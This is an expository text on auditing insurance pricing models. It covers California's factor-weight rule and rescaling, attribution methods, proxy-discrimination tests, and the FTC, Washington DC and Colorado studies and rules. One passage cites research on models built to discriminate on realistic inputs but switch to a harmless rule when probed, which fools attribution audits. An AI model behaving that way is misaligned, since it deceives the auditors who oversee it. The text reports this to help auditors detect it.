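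The consumer groups lost in court but later got the rule changed. On their behalf, Savage (2006) presented weights from insurers' filings in *Auto Insurance Premiums in California*. In Farmers' 2002 filing, driving record weighed 59.94 and the two zip code inputs weighed 63.40 and 57.49. The average for all optional inputs was 13.96. Regulations adopted in 2006 ended the averaging and required each optional input to weigh less than driving experience. Insurers sued, and a judge upheld the new rules in February 2007, according to Insurance Journal's *Calif. Judge Rules Against Auto Insurers in Lawsuit over ZIP Codes* (2007).

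Insurance Journal's *California insurers sue department to stop auto insurance regulations* (2006) quotes an official who said that under the new rules "ZIP codes can be the fourth most important factor". That is true of each area input on its own, but the rules still treat an area's claims frequency and claims severity as separate inputs, so the two together can outweigh driving record.

### Passing the test by rescaling

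The current formula, in the California Code of Regulations' *Factor Weights*, calculates an input's weight directly from its relativities:

weight = Σ |*Rᵢ* − *R*| × *Eᵢ* × *B*

Here *Rᵢ* is the relativity of category *i*, *R* is the average relativity, *Eᵢ* is the share of cars in the category, and *B* is the base rate. The California Department of Insurance's *Private Passenger Auto Class Plan Filing Instructions* (2011) interpret the base rate as the average rate. A real California insurer would also need mileage and experience, but the invented insurer's two inputs are enough to show how the formula works:

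- Driving record: |0.9 − 1| × 0.8 × $1,000 + |1.4 − 1| × 0.2 × $1,000 = $160
- Area: |0.8 − 1| × 0.5 × $1,000 + |1.2 − 1| × 0.5 × $1,000 = $200

Area outweighs driving record, so the order is wrong. (Average Class would have put record first, by 0.5 to 0.4.) The regulation tells the insurer how to correct this:

new relativity = (old relativity − average) × correction factor + average

With a correction factor of 0.799, the area relativities become 0.8402 and 1.1598, and the weight of area falls to $159.80. Driving record now has the largest weight, by 20 cents. The regulation discourages a wider margin, since a corrected input may not outweigh the next one by more than 0.25.

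The insurer may also leave area alone and increase the weight of driving record. A correction factor of 1.251 changes the record relativities to about 0.875 and 1.50 and raises the weight to $200.16. Both corrections satisfy the rule, but they produce different premiums:

| Area and record | Original | Area reduced | Record increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, no accident | $720 | $756 | $700 |
| A, accident | $1,120 | $1,176 | $1,200 |
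| B, no accident | $1,080 | $1,044 | $1,050 |
| B, accident | $1,680 | $1,624 | $1,800 |

An accident-free driver in area A pays more after one correction and less after the other. Insurers had shown the court the same pattern in a sample of ten cars, and the court called the differences "entirely arbitrary". Reducing area's weight also narrows the gap in average premiums between members of the protected group and non-members from $240 to about $192, while the other correction, increasing the weight of driving record, leaves it unchanged.

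The insurer can make either correction without new evidence about claims. If claims cost 50% more in area B than in area A, reducing the weight given to area makes drivers in area A pay part of the cost of area B's claims. If claims cost the same in both areas, drivers in area B still pay about 16% more than they should after the correction. Whether a company passes this test therefore doesn't show whether its prices reflect the cost of claims.

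The rule can still serve its purpose. The voters wanted area to have less influence on premiums, and in the first correction it does. Hunstad observed that some people who objected to rescaling on actuarial grounds accepted the common practice of changing relativities for marketing reasons. But an auditor should treat a passing rank as evidence only about the final prices. California requires insurers to show any correction in their filings, and an auditor elsewhere should ask for the relativities before and after any correction.

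An input's weight also depends on who the customers are. In an example from the court's opinion, two insurers use the same mileage relativities and each has two drivers. One insurer's drivers are both in the average category, so mileage has a weight of zero. The other has one high-mileage driver and one low-mileage driver, and mileage has a weight of $200. California lets an insurer calculate weights from its own cars, from the data it used for the sequential analysis, or from a 10,000-vehicle sample that the state supplies. If the order of two inputs changes with the sample, an insurer can choose the sample that gives the order it prefers.

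### Permutation importance

California's formula needs relativities, which a random forest doesn't have. Breiman proposed a more general measure, now called permutation importance, in *Random Forests* (2001). The auditor shuffles one input among the cases, so that each driver gets some other driver's area, for example, and runs the model again. If the predictions get much worse, the input was important to their accuracy:

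importance of *j* = average *L*(*y*, *m*(*x* with *j* shuffled)) − average *L*(*y*, *m*(*x*))

*L* measures the error between the actual outcome *y* and the model's output *m*(*x*).

This version can badly mislead someone auditing prices. Suppose claims cost the same in both areas. The invented insurer's area relativities are then pure error, and shuffling them replaces one set of errors with another of the same average size. The permutation importance of area would be zero, even though moving to area B raises a driver's premium by half.

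To measure reliance, the auditor should compare the model's outputs before and after shuffling an input, without using the claims. Shuffling record changes the invented insurer's premiums by $160 on average, and shuffling area changes them by $200. These averages match the California weights because the two calculations are equivalent when the inputs are independent and have two categories each. Squaring the changes before averaging them gives 83,200 for both inputs. The results are equal because shuffling record changes fewer drivers' premiums but by larger amounts, and squaring gives large changes extra influence.

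### Shapley values

Permutation importance describes the model's behavior over many cases, but a customer is more likely to ask what determined her own price. For example, a driver in area B with an accident on her record pays $1,680, when the average is $1,000. Her record and area together account for the extra $680, but their effects multiply, so it isn't obvious how much of it to attribute to each.

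If the auditor starts from the average and adds her record first, the expected premium rises by $400, to $1,400. Adding her area then raises it by $280. In the other order, area adds $200 and record adds $480. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game, is the average of an input's contributions over all possible orders. It is ($400 + $480) ÷ 2 = $440 for her record and ($200 + $280) ÷ 2 = $240 for her area.

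The general formula is

φⱼ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *n* is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when the auditor knows only the inputs in *S*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. Sequential analysis, by contrast, uses a single order chosen by law.

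Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties: the shares add up to the total, two inputs that contribute equally get equal shares, an input that never contributes gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two games. Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted the rule to machine learning as SHAP, which is now very common. With many inputs, software usually has to estimate the shares from a sample of the orders in which inputs can be added, or use the structure of the model.

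### Quantitative input influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, let the auditor choose what to explain. It could be one person's result, the average result for a group, or the difference between two groups. If *Q* is the chosen quantity, then

influence of *j* = *Q*(*x*) − *Q*(*x* with *j* replaced by a random draw)

The random value comes from the input's overall distribution and does not depend on the person's other inputs. Datta and colleagues also measured the joint influence of sets of inputs and used Shapley values to divide that influence among the individual inputs.

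This is especially useful if *Q* is the $240 gap between members and non-members. Giving every driver a random area removes the gap, so the influence of area is $240. The gap doesn't change when records are randomized instead, so the influence of record is zero. The other measures show that record strongly affects premiums, but they don't show that it contributes nothing to the gap.

### Why the methods disagree

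For the same two-input price formula, the methods give every possible ranking:

| Measure | Record | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Average Class | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| California's formula | $160 | $200 |
| Permutation, average change in premium | $160 | $200 |
| Permutation, average squared change | 83,200 | 83,200 |
| Shapley shares, driver with an accident in area B | $440 | $240 |
| Influence on the gap between groups | $0 | $240 |

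All of these figures are calculated correctly, yet a company can cite two rows of the table to support its claim that record matters more than area, and a critic can cite three others to rebut it. Before seeing any results, the auditor should therefore choose a measure that matches the wording of the promise.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect. The shares of $440 and $240 compare the driver with the average. If the baseline is instead an accident-free driver in area A, who pays $720, the share for record is $500 and the share for area is $460. If the baseline is an accident-free driver in area B, the share for record is the full $600 and the share for area is zero, because both drivers live in the same area. For the same reason, a company that always compares customers with their neighbors will find that location doesn't matter.

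Shuffling can also create impossible cases, such as an 18-year-old with 14 years of driving experience, and the model's outputs for them count toward the importance of both inputs. A dishonest company could exploit the use of such unrealistic cases. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on realistic cases but switched to a harmless rule when the inputs looked artificial (*Fooling LIME and SHAP*, 2020). Popular attribution methods then often failed to identify race as the main input.

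Filling in the missing inputs from similar drivers avoids most impossible cases, but it changes what the shares measure. Suppose the invented insurer collects group membership but gives everyone a relativity of 1.0 for it, so membership doesn't affect the premium. Suppose also that a member lives in area B, and leave driving record aside. If the auditor fills in her area from all drivers, membership gets a share of $0 and area gets $200. If the auditor fills it in from other members, her expected premium rises from $1,000 to $1,120 once her membership is known, because most members live in area B. Membership then gets $60 and area gets $140.

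The formula doesn't use membership, so the $60 reflects what membership indicates about area. That figure could be useful in a search for proxies, but it would be unfair to treat it as evidence that the insurer broke a promise not to use membership. To check such a promise, an auditor should fill in missing inputs with values drawn from all drivers and watch for impossible cases.

Dividing the credit is harder with text because an email has no fixed list of inputs. The share that goes to a mention of a religious holiday depends on whether the auditor removes a word, a sentence or a paragraph, much as the weight of area in California depended on how many inputs it was split into.

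### What the impossibility results prove

Some methods, including Shapley values, divide the difference between a model's output and a baseline among the inputs. With these methods, an input's share in the sum of two models also equals the sum of its shares in each. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, if the model can be flexible enough, such shares may be no better than random guessing for predicting how the output will respond to a change in an input.

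For example, suppose a premium depends only on mileage, and a driver pays $1,200 when the average is $1,000. Mileage is the only input, so it must be assigned the full $200 difference. This attribution is the same whether the premium is still rising at her mileage or has passed a peak and is falling, so she can't use it to work out whether driving another 500 miles would cost more or less.

The theorem describes what can happen when an auditor knows little about the shape of the model. It doesn't undermine an audit of the invented insurer, whose formula is simple and fully known, but it matters much more for a neural network. As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggested deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model repeatedly to find out. In practice, that often means a counterfactual test. If a company promises that an input has no effect, the auditor should change that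 input and check whether the output changes, which requires no attribution method.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, address a different problem, which arises when inputs are correlated. They consider three properties that a ranking of inputs might have:

- It is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the company retrains the model.
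- It is complete if it ranks every pair of inputs.

No ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete if retraining can reverse the order of two correlated inputs. The proof is short. Suppose one version of the model relies more on income and another relies more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking must put one of them first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both versions, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one version.

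The theorem is correct but adds little to its own assumption, because if two models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking can fit both. The practical question is how often retraining causes such reversals. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed, which suggests that the problem is common.

They also explain how it arises in boosted trees, a type of model that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. When two inputs are correlated, the one the model picks first absorbs most of the information they share, much as the first input does in California's sequential analysis. In their simplest theory, a correlation of 0.9 would make the model use the first input about 5.3 times as much as the other. In their simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

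The paper's thresholds are less reliable than its general point. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 and their true effects differed by 0.2, their order reversed 48% of the time in one experiment and never in another. An auditor shouldn't use either figure to decide whether to trust a real model's ranking.

Caraker and colleagues say that if a proxy and a harmless input are highly correlated and about equally important, the conclusion of an audit for proxies is "a coin flip", and two independent audits will disagree half the time. But the two audits they describe examine different models, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model, with the same method and enough computation, will get the same answer. If retraining moves a model's reliance from zip code to income, a second audit should reach a different conclusion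 because the model has changed.

#### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models and averaging their attributions. In simulated data, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of reversals among correlated inputs from 16–19% to 3–4%. If two inputs are interchangeable, their average attributions tend toward a tie, so the method may not rank every pair.

An average over many trained models describes what a company's training process tends to produce, and a regulator who wants to approve the process could use it. But it can poorly describe the model that set a particular customer's price. Suppose the invented insurer records both a driver's area and the nearest claims office, and everyone in area A uses one office while everyone in area B uses the other. Half the time, training produces a model that relies only on area, and the other half, one that relies only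 on the office. Averaged over many models, each input has a weight of $100, but in the deployed model, one has a weight of $200 and the other has none.

The same objection applies to the paper's main example. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Caraker and colleagues suggest naming income and the debt ratio jointly, based on the average, and call this "stable, honest, and compliant". Such a notice would be stable, but it would wrongly cite income as a reason if the model that rejected the applicant used only the debt ratio.

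An auditor can avoid much of this trouble by treating correlated inputs as a group, as Birnbaum did with California's optional inputs. Shuffling area and claims office together changes premiums by $200 on average, whichever of them the model uses. The auditor can report that figure for location as a whole, then report how much of it comes from each input in the deployed model. If the company retrains often, this breakdown may be out of date within weeks, so the auditor should repeat that part of the test on each new version.

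## Testing whether permitted inputs stand in for a prohibited one

An auditor can measure how strongly area affects premiums without learning why. Area may predict claims because of local roads and traffic, or because it indicates who belongs to a protected group whose claims cost more for some other reason. The price formula looks the same in both cases, so the auditor needs data on claims and group membership to tell them apart. The auditor also has to define "proxy discrimination", because legislators, lawyers and actuaries use the term differently.

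### Competing definitions

The narrowest definition of proxy discrimination requires intent. The model law from NCOIL, the state legislators' association, defines it as "the intentional substitution of a neutral factor" for a protected characteristic in order to discriminate. An auditor could show this only with evidence of what the company's staff were trying to do, such as emails or minutes. If a machine learning model came to rely on a close proxy for race without anyone intending it, that would not meet the definition.

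In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz dropped intent from the definition of proxy discrimination. They required that a practice disproportionately harm a protected group and that it be useful to the company at least partly because of its link with that group. Using area would qualify if some of its power to predict claims came from revealing membership in the group. They argued that AI makes this more common, because a model trained only to predict well will find stand-ins for any predictive characteristic it isn't given.

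Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Insurers' use of external consumer data and information sources* (2021), an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses outside data that correlate with race or another protected characteristic, and this leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group. The outcome must also be one that "exceeds the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs. Unequal prices alone are therefore not enough, but the law doesn't specify how much correlation is reasonable.

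Actuaries have no single definition of proxy discrimination. Their traditional standard, actuarial justification, requires only that prices match expected costs, so it doesn't address proxies. But some actuarial researchers hold a view close to Prince and Schwarcz's. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (2022), by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, treats a price as indirectly discriminatory if the pricing method uses permitted inputs to infer the protected one.

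No statistical test can establish intent. For the other definitions, an auditor can check whether the inputs predict a person's group, then measure how much of an input's link with cost is due to group membership, and then compare what the groups pay.

### Predicting the group from the inputs

For the first test, the auditor trains a model to predict group membership from the permitted inputs. In the invented insurer example, a model using area alone predicts the group correctly for 80% of drivers.

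The auditor should test the inputs together as well as separately, because some reveal the group only in combination, as "single" and "car" did in the credit data that Sonna and Grastien used.

An input that predicts group membership poorly on average can also have a value that identifies some members with certainty. Suppose half of an insurer's customers belong to a protected group, and 1% of those members have an occupation code that no other customer has. The correlation between the code and the group is only about 0.07, but everyone with the code is a member. A flexible model could treat those people differently.

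Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposed a test for such cases. Sharma works at Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning, although the paper presents its views as the author's own and says nothing about whether Upstart uses the method. The test measures an input's "proxy capacity". The auditor divides the input's values into regions, finds the region with the highest share of group members, and flags the input if that share reaches a threshold *T*:

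*T* = *B*π ÷ (1 − π + *B*π)

Here π is the group's share of all customers, and *B* is the strength of evidence that the company or auditor requires. Strength is the percentage of members who are in the region divided by the percentage of non-members who are. Area B contains 80% of members and 20% of non-members, so the strength of evidence there is 4.

The formula keeps the test from being much stricter for some groups than for others. With a fixed threshold of 95% membership, an input would need a *B* of 19 to be flagged for a group that makes up half the customers, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. If the auditor instead sets *B* at 4 for both groups, the threshold is 80% for the larger group and about 11% for the smaller one.

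The company's choices still matter a lot. Sharma suggests that *B* should reflect an organization's own position, and that inputs people already accept, such as credit scores, can serve as reference points. But a company that sets its threshold just above the value for credit scores guarantees that credit scores will pass.

Small regions can also contain a high share of members by chance. If half the customers are members and each region holds ten people, about one region in 18 will contain at least eight members by chance, so an auditor who examines a hundred regions should expect to find five or six of these. Sharma recommends confidence intervals and a correction for the number of regions, and an auditor should insist on both.

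Sharma also offers an alternative to removing a flagged input. A second model calculates a correction from the customer's other inputs, and the company adds it to the flagged one:

adjusted input = original input + correction(other inputs)

The corrections are trained to make the input a weaker proxy while changing it no more than necessary. Sharma reports that, on synthetic and public data, the adjusted inputs revealed less about group membership and gave better predictions than removing the input did.

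Adjusting the input may not remove the information from the pricing model. The correction depends only on the other inputs, which the pricing model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original input. Sharma's test examines one input at a time, so an auditor should test the adjusted input together with the others.

Even a perfect predictor of the group might not affect anyone's price, since a model can receive an input that has no effect on its output. Auditors also need data on claims, because the first test can't distinguish an input that predicts claims independently of the group from one that predicts them only because it is correlated with the group.

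### Adding the group to the cost model

The second test compares two models of expected cost, one without group membership and one with it. If an input's effect shrinks when the auditor adds group membership, the input was partly a proxy for it.

Suppose the invented insurer's claims data show these expected costs, averaged over driving records:

| | Outside the group | In the group | Average for the area |
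|---|---|---|---|
| Area A | $740 | $1,040 | $800 |
| Area B | $960 | $1,260 | $1,200 |

The averages reflect members' share of drivers, which is 20% in area A and 80% in area B. They equal the average premiums the insurer charges in each area, so its prices are fully justified actuarially.

Without information on the group, the model estimates that moving from A to B adds $400. But a non-member costs only $220 more in B than in A, and so does a member. The other $180 arises because B has more members, who cost $300 more than non-members in either area:

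$400 = $220 + $300 × (0.8 − 0.2)

So $180 of area's $400 apparent effect, or 45%, came from area standing in for group membership. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. It occurs only when the input correlates with the group and the group's costs differ with the other inputs held fixed. If either number in the last term were zero, area would have no proxy effect.

Definitions of proxy discrimination differ on how large this share must be. Sharma cites a Federal Reserve definition under which an input is a proxy only if its power to predict comes entirely from its link with the group. Area is not a proxy by that standard, because $220 remains. Prince and Schwarcz's definition would cover area, because part of its usefulness comes from the group. Sharma objects to definitions like the Federal Reserve's because whether an input counts as a proxy depends on the outcome the model predicts.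 That seems to be an advantage in an audit of prices, because area might stand in for the group when predicting theft claims but not collisions.

The $300 difference between the groups may reflect mileage. If members cost more because they drive further to work, membership is standing in for mileage, and adding mileage to both models could reduce the $300 and, with it, the $180. The auditor should include the available legitimate risk information before adding group membership, and should describe any remaining difference as one the data don't explain, not as an effect of membership.

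Where several permitted inputs correlate with each other, the auditor should test them together, because retraining can shift the credit from one to another.

### Prices without the proxy effect

Lindholm and colleagues turned the same calculation into a way of setting prices. The insurer first estimates costs with the group included. It then averages over the group, using the same proportions for every customer:

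price(*x*) = Σ *μ*(*x*, *p*) × P(*p*)

Here *μ*(*x*, *p*) is the expected cost for someone with permitted inputs *x* and group *p*, and P(*p*) is the share of all customers in that group. Half of the invented insurer's drivers are members, so the price is ($740 + $1,040) ÷ 2 = $890 in area A and ($960 + $1,260) ÷ 2 = $1,110 in area B. The difference is the $220 that area explains by itself.

An ordinary model that leaves out group membership also averages over it, but it uses the proportions within each area. A driver in B then pays more because most of her neighbors are members.

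| How the insurer sets prices | Area A | Area B | Members' average | Non-members' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, using the group | $740 or $1,040 | $960 or $1,260 | $1,216 | $784 | $432 |
| Cost, ignoring the group | $800 | $1,200 | $1,120 | $880 | $240 |
| Discrimination-free | $890 | $1,110 | $1,066 | $934 | $132 |

Under an outcome definition, the "discrimination-free" method does not remove all discrimination. It removes area's role as a stand-in but keeps area's own relationship with cost. A $132 gap remains because members still tend to live in the area that costs more for everyone.

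Insurers may object that the new prices follow costs less closely. A non-member in area A costs $740 and would pay $890 instead of $800, so a competitor that ignored the group could offer her a cheaper policy. The insurer also needs to know or estimate each customer's group when it builds the model, but not when it quotes a price. If the cost difference between members and non-members differed between the two areas, the new prices would not add up to total costs, so the insurer would have to rescale them.

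An auditor can use the calculation without asking the insurer to adopt it. The discrimination-free prices imply a relativity for area B about 1.25 times that for area A, while the insurer charges 1.5 times as much in B. By comparing the two, the company can see how much of its relativity depends on who lives in each area.

### The federal study of credit-based insurance scores

US insurers price car insurance partly with scores that summarize a customer's credit history. In 2003, Congress ordered a study of these scores that included checking whether they act as a proxy for race. The resulting report, the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), remains an unusually complete example of such a test.

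The data came from five insurers that together held 27% of the car insurance market in 2000, and covered 1.4 million policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001. The FTC did most of its analysis on a sub-sample of about 400,000 policies. It matched customers to race and ethnicity records held by the Social Security Administration and filled some gaps with estimates. It had no data on individual incomes, so it used the median income of each customer's neighborhood.

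The scores differed sharply between groups. Among African Americans, 26% were in the lowest tenth of scores and 3% in the highest. The median score was at the 23rd percentile of all scores for African Americans, the 32nd for Hispanics and the 54th for non-Hispanic whites. The scores would therefore do well on the first test.

The FTC then tested whether scores predict claims among members of the same group. If scores didn't, all of their predictive power would come from differences between groups. Scores did predict claims within each group, though the estimates were noisy for the smaller groups.

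Next, it checked whether racial and ethnic groups differed in risk in a way that scores could stand in for. With the other risk information accounted for, but not the scores, insurers paid out 48% more on African Americans than on non-Hispanic whites for bodily injury liability, 43% more for collision and 63% more for comprehensive coverage, which includes theft. For property damage liability, only Asians had significantly higher payouts, and their scores were similar to everyone else's, so scores were unlikely to be a proxy there. Adding race and income to the model did not weaken the scores' effect for that coverage.

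For the other coverages, adding race, ethnicity and neighborhood income reduced the estimated risk of people in the lowest tenth of scores, relative to those in the highest:

| Coverage | Relative risk without the additions | With them | Share of the extra risk that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 | 8% |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 | 10% |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 | 22% |

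The last column corresponds to the invented insurer's 45%. The FTC urged caution about comprehensive coverage because it had a poor measure of how theft risk varies between places. Race may have stood in for neighborhood, which would make the proxy effect look larger than it was.

The FTC also calculated how using scores changed each group's average predicted risk. It rose by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics. When the FTC took the effect of scores from the model that included race, ethnicity and income, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. For this second calculation, it left the group effects out of the predictions and rescaled the predictions to match total claims, much as Lindholm and colleagues would later do. But it corrected only the effect of scores and left any proxy effects in the other inputs.

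On these figures, about a tenth of the effect on African Americans and a sixth of the effect on Hispanics came from the scores acting as a proxy. The FTC found proxy effects of roughly similar proportions in several ordinary inputs. For example, its measure of geographic risk raised Hispanics' predicted risk by 3.3% without the additions and by 2.2% with them.

The FTC concluded that scores have "little effect" as a proxy. That is a fair answer to the question it tested, but the disparity fell by only 1.1 points, to 8.9%. Someone who defines discrimination by outcomes would focus on the remaining 8.9%. The FTC also tried to build a score that predicted claims equally well with smaller differences between groups. It had 180 pieces of credit information to choose from and tried several methods, including training on white customers only, but none worked.

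The Federal Trade Commission (2007) announced that its commissioners had approved the report by four votes to one. Harbour (2007), who dissented, distrusted the underlying data and wrote that the work "fell short of the Commission's gold standard for rigor and completeness". In *Study of Insurance Scores Pursuant to Section 215*, three members of the majority, Majoras, Kovacic and Rosch (2007), called the report comprehensive.

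Harbour had reason to worry about the source of the policy data, which were a subset of what insurers had supplied for an earlier study commissioned by industry trade associations. The FTC checked the link between scores and claims against a separate claims database. The link held up overall, though it was weaker for some coverages in a later period. The check makes it less likely that the link is an artifact of the insurers' data, but it provides little evidence about the size of the proxy effect.

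### Comparing outcomes in Washington, DC

The third test compares what the groups pay. It requires the least information, since an auditor can run it without knowing how the model works, but its results are the hardest to interpret.

Washington, D.C.'s insurance regulator, the Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB), hired the algorithm auditing firm ORCAA to run this kind of test on car insurance. DISB's *Evaluating Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Automobile Insurance* covers 2019 to 2021 and is limited to policies with one car and one driver, which make up 64% of the city's total. Insurers don't record race, so ORCAA estimated it from names and addresses.

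DISB defined premiums as racially equitable if the difference between groups is small enough after accounting for allowed factors. This definition leaves open how to measure the difference, how small it must be, and which factors to allow. DISB measured the difference with linear regression and set no limit on its size. It allowed factors that had a "rational explanation" for their link with losses, such as driving record, and factors it didn't expect to correlate strongly with race, such as sex.

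Black drivers paid $1,031 a year on average and white drivers $705, a gap of $326. DISB added driver age, driving record, vehicle age, coverage limits and several other factors to the regression one after another. With all of them included, the gap was still $271.

DISB had the outcomes, but it didn't collect the inputs it most needed for the second test: credit-based scores, the value of the car, and discounts for home ownership and for buying several policies. Any of these could account for much of the $271, so that figure doesn't measure the amount of discrimination. Each would also raise the question of whether it stands in for a prohibited input.

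Differences in how people shop could also contribute to differences in premiums. Quotes from insurance agents were lower than those from other sales channels, and Black consumers were less likely to get quotes through agents. An auditor who compares average premiums will attribute such a difference to the pricing model unless the data include how each customer bought the policy.

DISB also compared premiums with losses for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020:

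| Estimated race | Average premium | Average loss | Losses as share of premiums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 60% |
| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 43% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 38% |
| White | $710 | $256 | 36% |

Black drivers paid $314 more than white drivers in this sample, but their losses were $355 higher. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the industry quickly cited the study as confirmation that its pricing is not unfairly discriminatory. The higher losses are strong evidence that insurers did not overcharge Black drivers as a group relative to cost, but they don't rule out proxies. The invented insurer's premiums also matched its costs in each area, even though 45% of the area effect stood in for the group.

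DISB said there was no evidence that Black and Hispanic drivers drove less safely. This is hard to reconcile with its finding that Black drivers filed more than twice as many claims as white drivers, unless the difference has causes other than how they drive. DISB suggested some, such as worse roads and less off-street parking, but did not test them.

It also argued that claims could explain little of the gap, because each claim raised a driver's next premium by only about $30. That argument is weak because insurers base prices on expected future losses, and one past claim is a poor measure of those.

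An auditor can ask a company what it did about possible bias before using an input, as DISB asked insurers about their rating factors. None of the insurers indicated that it had even checked whether a factor correlated with race. A company that says it avoids proxies should be able to produce the results of such a check.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

All three tests require the auditor to know who belongs to the group. When the company has no record, auditors commonly use Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), the method ORCAA used in Washington. It combines census figures on surnames and small areas with data on first names:

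P(race | name, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(address | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the auditor calculates the right-hand side for each race and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose 40% of people with a driver's surname belong to the protected group, so the odds that she is a member are 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67. She lives in area B, and members are four times as likely as non-members to live there, which raises the odds to 2.67. Her first name is twice as common among members, which raises them to 5.33, or a probability of 84%. The calculation assumes that names and addresses are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true because people with similar backgrounds often live near each other.

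ORCAA gave each person the most likely label, so the driver in this example would count as a member despite a 16% chance that she isn't one. It found a census block for about 94% of addresses and relied on names for the rest.

An auditor can't tell from the overall error rate how wrong the reported price gap will be. Members of the protected group pay the invented insurer $240 more on average than non-members. An auditor who labels everyone in area B a member and everyone in area A a non-member will be right 80% of the time but will report a gap of $400, because area determines both the label and the price. If another auditor's labels are also right 80% of the time but the mistakes are random, the reported gap will be $144.

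Using the probabilities instead of the most likely labels can help. If the auditor counts each driver in B as 80% member and 20% non-member, and does the reverse in A, the estimated gap is exactly $240. This works because the insurer's prices depend on nothing else related to the group. If the insurer instead charged each driver the expected cost for her own group and area, the true gap would be $432, but the auditor would still report $240.

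In Washington, insurers may not use territory in pricing, so the exaggeration in the first example should be less of a problem. But the method is more likely to mislabel Black people who live in mostly white neighborhoods, who may also have better credit scores than other Black residents. An auditor can't assume these errors cancel out.

Label errors distort the second test more. Suppose the auditor adds group labels that are right 80% of the time, with random errors, to the invented insurer's cost model. The area effect falls from $400 to about $352, so 12% of it appears to come from area standing in for the group, instead of 45%. The labels are too inaccurate to fully account for the group's part of the area effect. A small drop is therefore weak evidence against a proxy unless the auditor knows that the labels are accurate.

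In Sharma's test, using estimated race pulls each region's share of members toward the average for all customers, so a true proxy can fall below the threshold. Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to compensate. In any of the tests, the auditor should try to get self-reported race for a sample of the company's customers, compare it with the estimates and recalculate the results. Estimates that are accurate for the general population may be less accurate for the company's customers if they differ from that population.

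### Colorado's unfinished testing rule

A 2021 Colorado law required the state's insurance commissioner to write rules for testing insurers' outside data and models. The commissioner first adopted governance requirements for life insurers, which took effect in November 2023. The state had released a draft testing rule in September 2023, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025).

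The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* combines the second and third tests. It requires life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, then take these steps:

1. Compare approval rates and premiums for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. The insurer may account for policy type, amount of coverage, age, gender and tobacco use.
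2. Stop if the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level.
3. Stop if the difference in approval rates is under five percentage points or, for premiums, if the group's rate is less than 5% above the average for all policies.
4. Otherwise, model the approvals or premiums using all the inputs, with and without estimated race, and compare the coefficients.

If the coefficient of any outside input changes in the last step, that input counts as unfairly discriminatory under the draft, and the insurer must fix the problem.

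The significance requirement favors small insurers. An insurer with 100 Black and 100 white applicants and an approval rate of around 80% could approve the two groups at rates ten points apart without the gap being statistically significant. Errors in estimated race can hide differences too. If a group pays 8% more than average, random errors like those in the earlier example would make the difference look like 4.8%, and testing would stop.

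The invented insurer could also fail the draft's test despite removing a proxy. With the discrimination-free prices, members of the protected group would pay 6.6% more than the average customer, above the draft's 5% threshold.

The fourth step has a more basic flaw, because it models the insurer's decisions instead of its claims costs. The invented insurer's premium depends entirely on area and driving record. Once both are in the regression, adding group membership doesn't change the coefficient of area, so the test finds no proxy. To find the 45%, an auditor has to model claims costs, as the FTC did.

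In practice, some coefficients will change slightly anyway, because a regression only approximates a complicated pricing formula. The draft sets no minimum for the change, so an input would fail the test even if the change were trivial. For approvals, the draft prescribes logistic regression, in which adding any useful predictor usually changes the other coefficients, even if the inputs are uncorrelated. The test could therefore miss a real proxy or flag a harmless input.

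The life insurers' trade association presented its own version in June 2024. Colorado also began gathering data for a car insurance rule, and actuaries commented on this in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025). In October 2025, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* extended the governance requirements to car and health insurers. It requires them to keep a description of their testing, "conducted pursuant to requirements established by the Division", but the Division had not yet established those testing requirements.

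The state dealt with this gap by waiving the reports. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) excused life insurers from describing their tests in 2024 and 2025, but not after that. A new version, issued on June 10, 2026, dropped the end date. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules for each.

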